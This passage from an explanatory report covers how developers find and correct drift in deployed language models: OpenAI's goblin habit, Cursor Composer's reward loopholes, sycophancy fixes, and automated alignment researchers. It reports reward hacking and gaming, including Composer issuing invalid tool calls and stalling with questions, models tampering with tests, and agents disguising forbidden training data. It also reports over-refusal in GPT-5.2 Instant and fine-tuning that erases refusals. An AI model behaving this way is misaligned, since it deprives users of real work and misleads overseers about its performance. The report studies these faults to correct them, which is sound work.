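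These corrections came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Epoch AI's table dates the model's release to 23 April, seven weeks after GPT-5.4's. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

Training the model on its own answers probably contributed. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the reward made such answers more common. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with other creatures such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Those examples would have stayed in the data even if the reward had been removed.

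OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. As a temporary measure, they added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to mention these creatures or any other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Users soon found the instruction and talked about it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that this attention prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation on 29 April.

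The instruction covered only Codex. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* describes people who ran the model through OpenClaw, a separate tool for delegating tasks to AI agents, and found that the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". A developer's prompt for one product is unlikely to help when another company's software supplies the instructions.

Outside tests gave mixed results. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes LMArena, which had seen the creature words in GPT models' answers on its own site. But the post also reports that GPT-5.5, asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, never mentioned a goblin, with or without the Codex prompt. Ten answers are too few to rule out even a fairly common habit, since a word that appears in a tenth of answers would be absent from all ten about a third of the time. Still, the result suggests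 that the goblins depended on the setting and that a few direct questions were a poor way to look for them.

OpenAI's account ends before the release of any model trained entirely without the faulty reward and the recycled examples. It therefore gives the date when the company found the cause, but not when the correction reached users or how well it worked.

### Why the goblins left the Nerdy personality

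OpenAI had applied the faulty reward only to answers with the Nerdy prompt, but the goblins also spread to answers without it. This prompted an independent experiment on how habits spread from one prompt to another. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate answers that always contained the word "Goblin". All the training examples for a given model had the same system prompt. They then counted goblins under that prompt and under others, and repeated the experiment with 15 training prompts and with three other behaviours, including sycophancy.

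How far the habit spread depended heavily on the prompt used in training. The proposed explanation is that a model's default persona, the one it adopts without special instructions, also influences its answers when it plays other roles. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes the shared part of the model, so the habit appears everywhere. Training under a more unusual prompt mostly changes how the model responds to that prompt.

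To test this, they fed 10,000 web texts to each model under each prompt, before any goblin training, and averaged the model's internal activations. They measured how unusual each prompt was by the distance between this average and the average with no system prompt. They then compared that distance with how much more often a behaviour appeared under its training prompt than under the others. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across the four behaviours, so behaviours learned under more unusual prompts tended to stay more confined to those prompts.

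This doesn't seem at first to fit OpenAI's case. The Nerdy prompt was far from ordinary. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under a playful-mentor prompt, which sounds much like the Nerdy one, the gap was 61.9 percentage points, so most of the habit remained tied to the prompt.

Part of the conflict arises because OpenAI compares relative increases, while Zhao and colleagues measure changes in percentage points. Suppose training raises goblin mentions from 1% to 4% of answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.013% to 0.05% without it. Both rates roughly quadruple, so OpenAI would report nearly the same relative rise. But the first rises by 3 percentage points and the second by less than 0.04, so Zhao and colleagues' measure would show a habit almost confined to Nerdy. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show a similar gap between the two rates, with a Nerdy answer about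 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other answer.

The model's earlier training may explain the rest. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins without a system prompt, then again under a different prompt. The average gap was only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Even unrelated training of this kind could help a later habit spread. OpenAI may have created similar conditions for GPT-5.5 by recycling answers with goblins into general fine-tuning data. But the models in the study had 4 and 8 billion parameters and learned the word by imitation instead of from a reward, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT could be very different.

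The same experiments produced a way to confine a habit. During training, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in how the model answers when it has no system prompt:

loss = task loss + KL(f₀ ‖ f_θ)

Here f₀ is the starting model and f_θ is the model in training, and the KL divergence compares their answers without a system prompt. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF discourages changes under the training prompts, whereas this one allows changes under the training prompt and discourages them elsewhere. The table shows how often goblins appeared after training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which is so close to the default that the habit would normally spread.

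| Model | Penalty | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

A penalty like this could have confined the goblin habit to the Nerdy personality when the reward first produced it. It would have done little for GPT-5.5 if the fine-tuning examples had already taught the habit, because the penalty preserves the starting model's behaviour, including its faults.

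A variant of the penalty also reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any solution that supplied its own test and passed it. With the training prompt, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8% of its answers after ordinary training and 0.2% after training with the penalty. Accuracy with the penalty was 44.2%, up from 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the reward hacking, but accuracy reached 40.7%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the reduction in reward hacking is more certain than the differences in accuracy.

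### Cursor's Composer, March 2026

Cursor trains Composer, the model in its coding tool, on the reactions of people using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can deliver a new version every five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' work with the current version.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
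3. It calculates how to change the model's parameters and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good enough, it releases the new version, whose users supply the data for the next cycle.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The reactions usually arrive within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit.

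Cursor had already used this approach for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

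so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In Tab, the zero for doing nothing was deliberate. Composer found two ways of earning something similar that Cursor had not intended.

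One correction involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. When Composer produced an invalid call, Cursor discarded the example from training, and Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 and a failed one −1. An attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%. A discarded example has no effect on training, so it works like a reward of 0, and on difficult tasks an invalid call is better than an attempt. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also earns −1, attempting the task is better whenever there is any chance of success.

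Deleting doubtful examples was the safest way to clean the preference datasets described earlier, but those datasets were static. Composer was producing its own data, so it could learn to produce whatever Cursor would throw away.

The other loophole was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it avoided a penalty by making none. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function, but did not say what the change was. One option would be a small penalty for each question. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2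 would make the model attempt an edit whenever its chance of success was above 40%, instead of 50%.

Cursor also published A/B results for Composer 1.5, the version it improved with this method. Edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time dropped by 10.3%. These figures cover the whole training programme, so they don't show the effect of either repair alone. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error, and didn't say whether the first two changes were relative or in percentage points.

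The edit measure may even have the same weakness as the reward. If Cursor counted the share of edits that survived, a model could raise that share by avoiding difficult edits, as Composer had learned to do by asking questions. The number of completed tasks would be harder to raise this way.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because people trying to finish their work will object to it. That is plausible for a coding tool that stops editing. GPT-4o's flattery was different, because users expose a fault only if it bothers them, and the people who tried the model liked it. Their approval helped OpenAI decide to release it. Even the evidence of Composer's fault with questions came from Cursor's monitoring, and Cursor did not say whether users had complained.

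Cursor did not publish dates for either fault. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates the company's post to 26 March 2026, by which time both repairs were complete. The five-hour figure is the shortest time between versions. It excludes the time Cursor took to recognise a fault and rewrite the reward, and Composer may have needed several more cycles to stop the behaviour.

### The delays at each step

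The table measures each delay from the date the company gives, or from the narrowest range its account allows. For the goblins, "noticed" means OpenAI's first count in November 2025, although the company did not treat the habit as serious until March.

| Step | GPT-4o's flattery | Goblins | Composer's two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reached users | 24–25 April 2025 | November 2025, possibly earlier | Not disclosed |
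| From reaching users to being noticed | 2–3 days | Under a month after GPT-5.1's launch | Not disclosed |
| From noticing to a published or known cause | 5 days, for an early assessment | 3–6 months; exact date not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| From noticing to first relief for users | Same day (system prompt); about 2 days (rollback complete) | About 4 months (Nerdy withdrawn) | Not disclosed |
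| From noticing to a corrected reward | Not disclosed | Under 6 months; exact date not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| From corrected reward to a new model in use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | As little as 5 hours for one version |
| From noticing to a corrected model in use | 102 days (GPT-5) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Measured effect of the trained correction | 69–75% less sycophancy than the latest GPT-4o | Not disclosed | Not disclosed separately |

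## What sets the speed of correction

Once a developer knows what is wrong, how long the correction takes depends mainly on which part of the system they change. A new sentence in a system prompt can reach every user the same day, while a corrected preference dataset has no effect until the developer trains on it. Quick fixes usually leave the source of the fault in place, so developers often need both a quick fix and a slow one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery.

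### Five routes to users

The delays in the table come from a handful of cases and experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

| Route | Delay | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | The instructions the model reads before each conversation | The habit itself, and products that use another prompt |
| Rollback | About a day | The whole update, including its improvements | Faults in the older version, and the labels and rewards behind the new one |
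| Short fine-tune | Hours to days, plus testing | Behaviour close to the new examples | The faulty reward, and often the ability to relapse |
| New reinforcement learning run | 5 hours for one Cursor update; undisclosed for a full run | Behaviour that the corrected reward favours or penalises | Habits to which the corrected reward is indifferent |
| Next model generation | 7 weeks to over 3 months | Potentially the data, labels, rewards and starting model | Faults in recycled data, and faults found after training began |

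An instruction in a prompt affects a model's behaviour only while it is in the prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about goblins, for users who wanted the model to mention them again.

Developers can also reduce sycophancy without any training by changing the prompt, but the wording matters. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement with a claim shifted when the user's phrasing leaned for or against it. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. This second approach takes more computation because the model reasons through an alternative before it answers.

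At the slow end, a fault may fade over several model generations without anyone learning exactly why. In an alignment assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models. It could not identify a single root cause, and it offered updated training environments only as a hypothesis for the improvement. A developer in that position can't be sure which future change would bring the fault back.

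### The arithmetic of repeated correction

A simple model illustrates how cycle time, the strength of each correction and the age of the measurements interact, but no company has published the numbers needed to fit it.

Suppose each cycle removes a fraction g of the drift. After k cycles, the share left is

(1 − g)^k

At g = 0.5, about 6% of the original error remains after four cycles. Four cycles take 20 hours if each lasts five hours, and a year if each lasts three months.

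Users experience the drift while it shrinks. If a cycle lasts T, and the developer first needs a time D to recognise the fault and find its cause, the total exposure is equivalent to full drift for

D + T/g

With g at 0.5, the second term is 10 hours for the fast loop and six months for the slow one. Even if the fast loop removes only a tenth of the drift per cycle, the term is 50 hours. But D can be much longer than the second term. OpenAI took about four months to find the cause of the goblins after first counting them. With a delay that long, cutting the cycle from a week to five hours would save about two weeks out of four and a half months.

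New drift may also appear while the developer is removing the old. If each cycle adds an amount u and removes a fraction g of the existing drift, the total settles at u/g. For example, if every new model adds 2 percentage points of flattery and each correction removes half of what it finds, flattery settles at 4 points. Removing everything the developer finds would still leave 2 points, because the latest addition has not yet been corrected. To get below that, the developer has to reduce u, for instance with clearer guidelines and better labels. Shorter cycles also help if drift builds up steadily over time. They help less if training itself creates the drift, as it did with Composer, because each extra cycle can add more.

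Corrections may also rest on old measurements. GPT-5.5, for example, was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins. If each correction responds to the drift of one cycle earlier, then

d_{k+1} = d_k − g·d_{k−1}

The table follows a drift of 100 that appears suddenly. Negative numbers represent the opposite fault, such as coldness in place of flattery.

| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
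|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 31 | 19 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| g = 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −13 | 0 | 6 |
| g = 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At g = 0.5 the drift has gone by the third cycle, but the next correction still responds to the 50 measured in the second, so the model overshoots. To find where this begins, try a solution of the form d_k = λ^k, which gives

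λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4g)) / 2

When g is above 1/4, the number under the square root is negative and the drift swings back and forth across zero. Each cycle multiplies the size of the swings by √g, so they die out more slowly as g rises and stop dying out at g = 1. A developer working from old measurements should therefore correct less at each step, or measure the model again before correcting it.

None of this helps if the measurement is biased. If users are happiest with 20 points of flattery and the correction is based on their ratings, the model settles at 20 points whatever the value of g, and shorter cycles only get it there sooner.

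### Why a habit can outlast its reward

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty implies that a habit will not fade just because the developer deletes the reward that caused it. Training multiplies the starting model's odds of a trait by exp(b/β), where b is the reward for the trait. Deleting the reward sets b to zero, and exp(0) is 1, so the odds stay where they were.

In the earlier example, a slight preference for compliments raised the share of answers containing them from 1% to 36%. If the next run starts from that model, uses it as the reference for the KL penalty and has a corrected reward that is neutral on compliments, the optimum is still 36%. In practice the rate may drift, or fall because compliments take up space that a better answer would use, but the corrected reward doesn't specifically push it back to 1%.

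The developer can restart from a model saved before the drift, which brings the rate back to 1% but means repeating any useful training done since. The result of the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed also depends on which model training starts from, because the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that model already has.

Filtering helps when the next model is first trained to imitate the drifted model's answers. Removing 90% of the answers that contain compliments would cut their share of the training examples from 36% to about 5%.

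A developer can correct the drifted model by training it further with an opposing reward. With the same β, a reward of −0.2 for compliments cancels the original +0.2 and returns the rate to 1%. The developer must then remove the opposing reward. If it stays in place for another run that starts from the corrected model, compliments fall to about 0.02% of answers, and the café owner whose budget is sound will probably never receive one.

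*Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, directly compared filtering with penalties on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat from its fine-tuning examples. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalising detected cheating during reinforcement learning also worked. Two other interventions brought cheating below 20% as well, but only filtering and the penalty preserved the model's legitimate performance. Filtering requires reliable detection of cheating once, on a fixed set of examples, whereas the penalty requires it throughout training.

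A model may be able to relearn a habit quickly even after the habit disappears from its answers. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) switched a model that was cheating on about 40% of its tasks to an accurate reward. After 80 training steps, cheating had fallen to 3%. When the faulty reward came back, the model reached a cheating rate of 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score on a separate probe of whether the model still had the strategy available fell only slightly, from 0.74 before the correction to 0.71 after it.

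The accurate reward worked so quickly because it opposed cheating by withholding reward from cheating answers. For a stylistic habit such as goblins, deleting the faulty signal may leave a reward that is merely neutral towards the habit. In the same study, closing two of three loopholes concentrated the model's cheating on the one still open. A developer who corrects one faulty signal therefore needs to look for the same behaviour under the others.

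Further training on other material doesn't reliably remove a habit either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests and trained them further on synthetic documents. Afterwards, one still tampered with the test file in 13% of attempts, compared with 0% for the ordinary version of the model. The other almost never tampered with the file, but in 39% of attempts it wrote special-case code that made an impossible test pass, compared with 16% for its ordinary version. Checking only for tampering would have missed the second model's remaining cheating.

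### How easily fine-tuning reverses a behaviour

Some behaviours can be corrected with very little training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a GPT-4o model that gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after OpenAI fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of such answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5%, even though the fault had come from code.

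The recovery was less complete than those percentages suggest. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so examples from an unrelated field seem to have suppressed the broader misbehaviour more than the insecure coding itself. The study warns against assuming that light fine-tuning will fix other kinds of misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common interventions can hide this kind so that it appears only in particular contexts, where an ordinary test would miss it.

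Small amounts of fine-tuning data can also break or restore a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B until they refused every harmful request in a benchmark. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples that contained no refusals. Afterwards, the models complied with between 60% and 86% of the harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero. When the models had been fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

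So few examples could hardly have taught the models what counts as harmful. Guo and colleagues argue that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer turned that recognition into a refusal. Without any retraining, forcing answers to begin with "I'm sorry" cut one Llama model's compliance from 60% to 2%. In another experiment, copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusing.

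A short fine-tune may therefore work best when the right behaviour is still in the model and the drift has only overridden it. Flattery may be harder to correct, because the model has to judge in each case whether praise is deserved. Guo and colleagues tested only two small models, neither of which they had aligned with reinforcement learning. Recovery mostly caused little loss in performance, but in one of the Llama cases it lowered the score on a reading comprehension test by 10.6 points.

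The ease of making such a correction also implies that it is easy to lose during later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues slowed the loss with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The Llama model that had received the most safety training complied with 11% of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the figures were 31% and 68%.

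Quick edits to a model's internal activations have the same weakness. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that adjusting single internal features reduced misalignment in open models to nearly normal rates. But *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that such changes do not always survive later training. When models edited to refuse less were fine-tuned on ordinary data, only 31% of the change survived on average, ranging from 56% in Llama-3-8B to none in SOLAR-10.7B. An edit that made answers shorter lasted better, with 73% surviving on average. A developer should therefore apply quick corrections late in training and test them again after any further stage.

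### When a correction goes too far

A developer who pushes hard against a fault can produce the opposite fault. The clearest documented case is OpenAI's safety experiment, in which the first model trained on annotators' ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. The reward model scored such refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, so the policy lost almost no reward by refusing.

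Mu and colleagues also tried correcting excessive caution with an opposing, rule-based reward. After they repaired the data, a medium-sized model trained on the annotators' ratings still refused about a quarter of harmless requests. Adding the rule-based reward, without changing the labels again, cut those refusals by 16 percentage points, while the share of answers free of unsafe content fell by about three points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the additional unsafe answers are, which the percentages do not measure.

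Training against sycophancy can make a model reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a simulated user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting the user accepted only 27–47% of these corrections. The study's own method, which rewards the reasoning behind an answer, raised acceptance to 65–80%. The models trained to resist the user would have scored well on a test that contained only mistaken users.

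A deployed model also seems to have gone too far. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, acknowledged that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely answer and could sound "overly cautious or preachy". When asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot, the older model began with a long account of what it could not do, while the new one asked for the weight of the arrow and the strength of the bow. OpenAI credited user feedback for the change and said that unnecessary refusals had fallen significantly, but gave no rate, although it did give figures for the fall in factual errors.

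OpenAI also admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, and quoted the phrase "Stop. Take a breath." This could be a side effect of the work on distressed users that the company released in October 2025, but OpenAI did not make that connection.

These cases are all reasons to measure the opposite fault before starting a correction. For flattery, that means testing whether the model agrees with users who are right and praises plans that deserve it, and stopping the correction when either result begins to worsen.

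### Fast and slow loops

Fast loops limit how long users are exposed to an error, and they make a mistaken correction quick to undo. But they can use only what can be measured within a cycle. User ratings arrive quickly but can reward flattery, while an expert's judgement of whether advice was sound may take weeks. With GPT-4o, a five-hour loop would have left even less time to discover that users had come to depend on the model.

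Sample size also limits the speed of correction. Detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.11% in the earlier example needed about 1.6 million answers per version. A product with 10,000 suitable answers an hour would need almost a week to collect them, so a five-hour cycle would release over 30 versions before anyone could measure that change in one of them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that rewards from real use are noisy and that Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Smaller companies probably can't match Cursor's pace.

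Cursor's own loop may slow down, because Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work alone for longer, with users checking in only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but it should also be clearer, because users would be judging finished work instead of a single edit.

Slow loops leave time for experts to read answers, for annotators to relabel data under a new guideline, and for testers to look for side effects. But a developer with long training runs usually starts the next model before it has finished studying the last one. A fault can then enter the new model through its data, as the goblins did. Better tracing of faults shortens this delay without rushing the review. OpenAI says its goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour.

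Measuring a model's internal features could give slow loops earlier warning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a feature associated with toxic characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. The model's answers began to fail the misalignment test only when bad examples made up between 25% and 75% of the data. The researchers already knew which fault they were looking for, so it is unproven whether the feature would warn of unfamiliar faults.

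A prompt change or a rollback can protect users while experts work out what went wrong. A fast training loop is reasonable when users readily notice the fault and object, as with broken code. When users enjoy the fault, the developer needs a slower measure, such as expert ratings, to decide when to stop the fast loop.

### Automated search for a fix

Once a fault is known, someone has to find a correction that works before the corrected model can be trained. AI agents can now do part of this search. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that automatically fine-tunes a model to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. A larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed in August 2026, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized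 Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), reports tests of agents on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks for the fault, and rejected it if its knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions had clearly worsened. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

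The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On the four faults where a human idea had improved the model without damaging its abilities, the agents took 8.6 hours to do this.

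The comparison favoured the agents, which saw their scores and tried again, while the people submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. The timings still show that an agent can find a promising method within a working day, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people.

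A promising method may still leave much of a fault uncorrected. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. On sycophancy, two runs with the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, so a quick search still depends on someone having built several good tests.

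The experiment closest to real production used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could change only the training data, and had to improve the model on all ten faults at once without making it refuse harmless requests more often. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

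The agent's 60 hours are not directly comparable with the 102 days between OpenAI's recognition of GPT-4o's flattery and the release of GPT-5, because the 60 hours include no human review or release. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the fine-tuning experiments give some reason to doubt that they would.

Agents that optimise a score can also engage in reward hacking during the search. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in some they disguised forbidden training data. The researchers reported no methods from the cheating attempts, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

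The search can begin only when there is a benchmark for the fault. People had to notice both GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins before an agent would have had anything to optimise.
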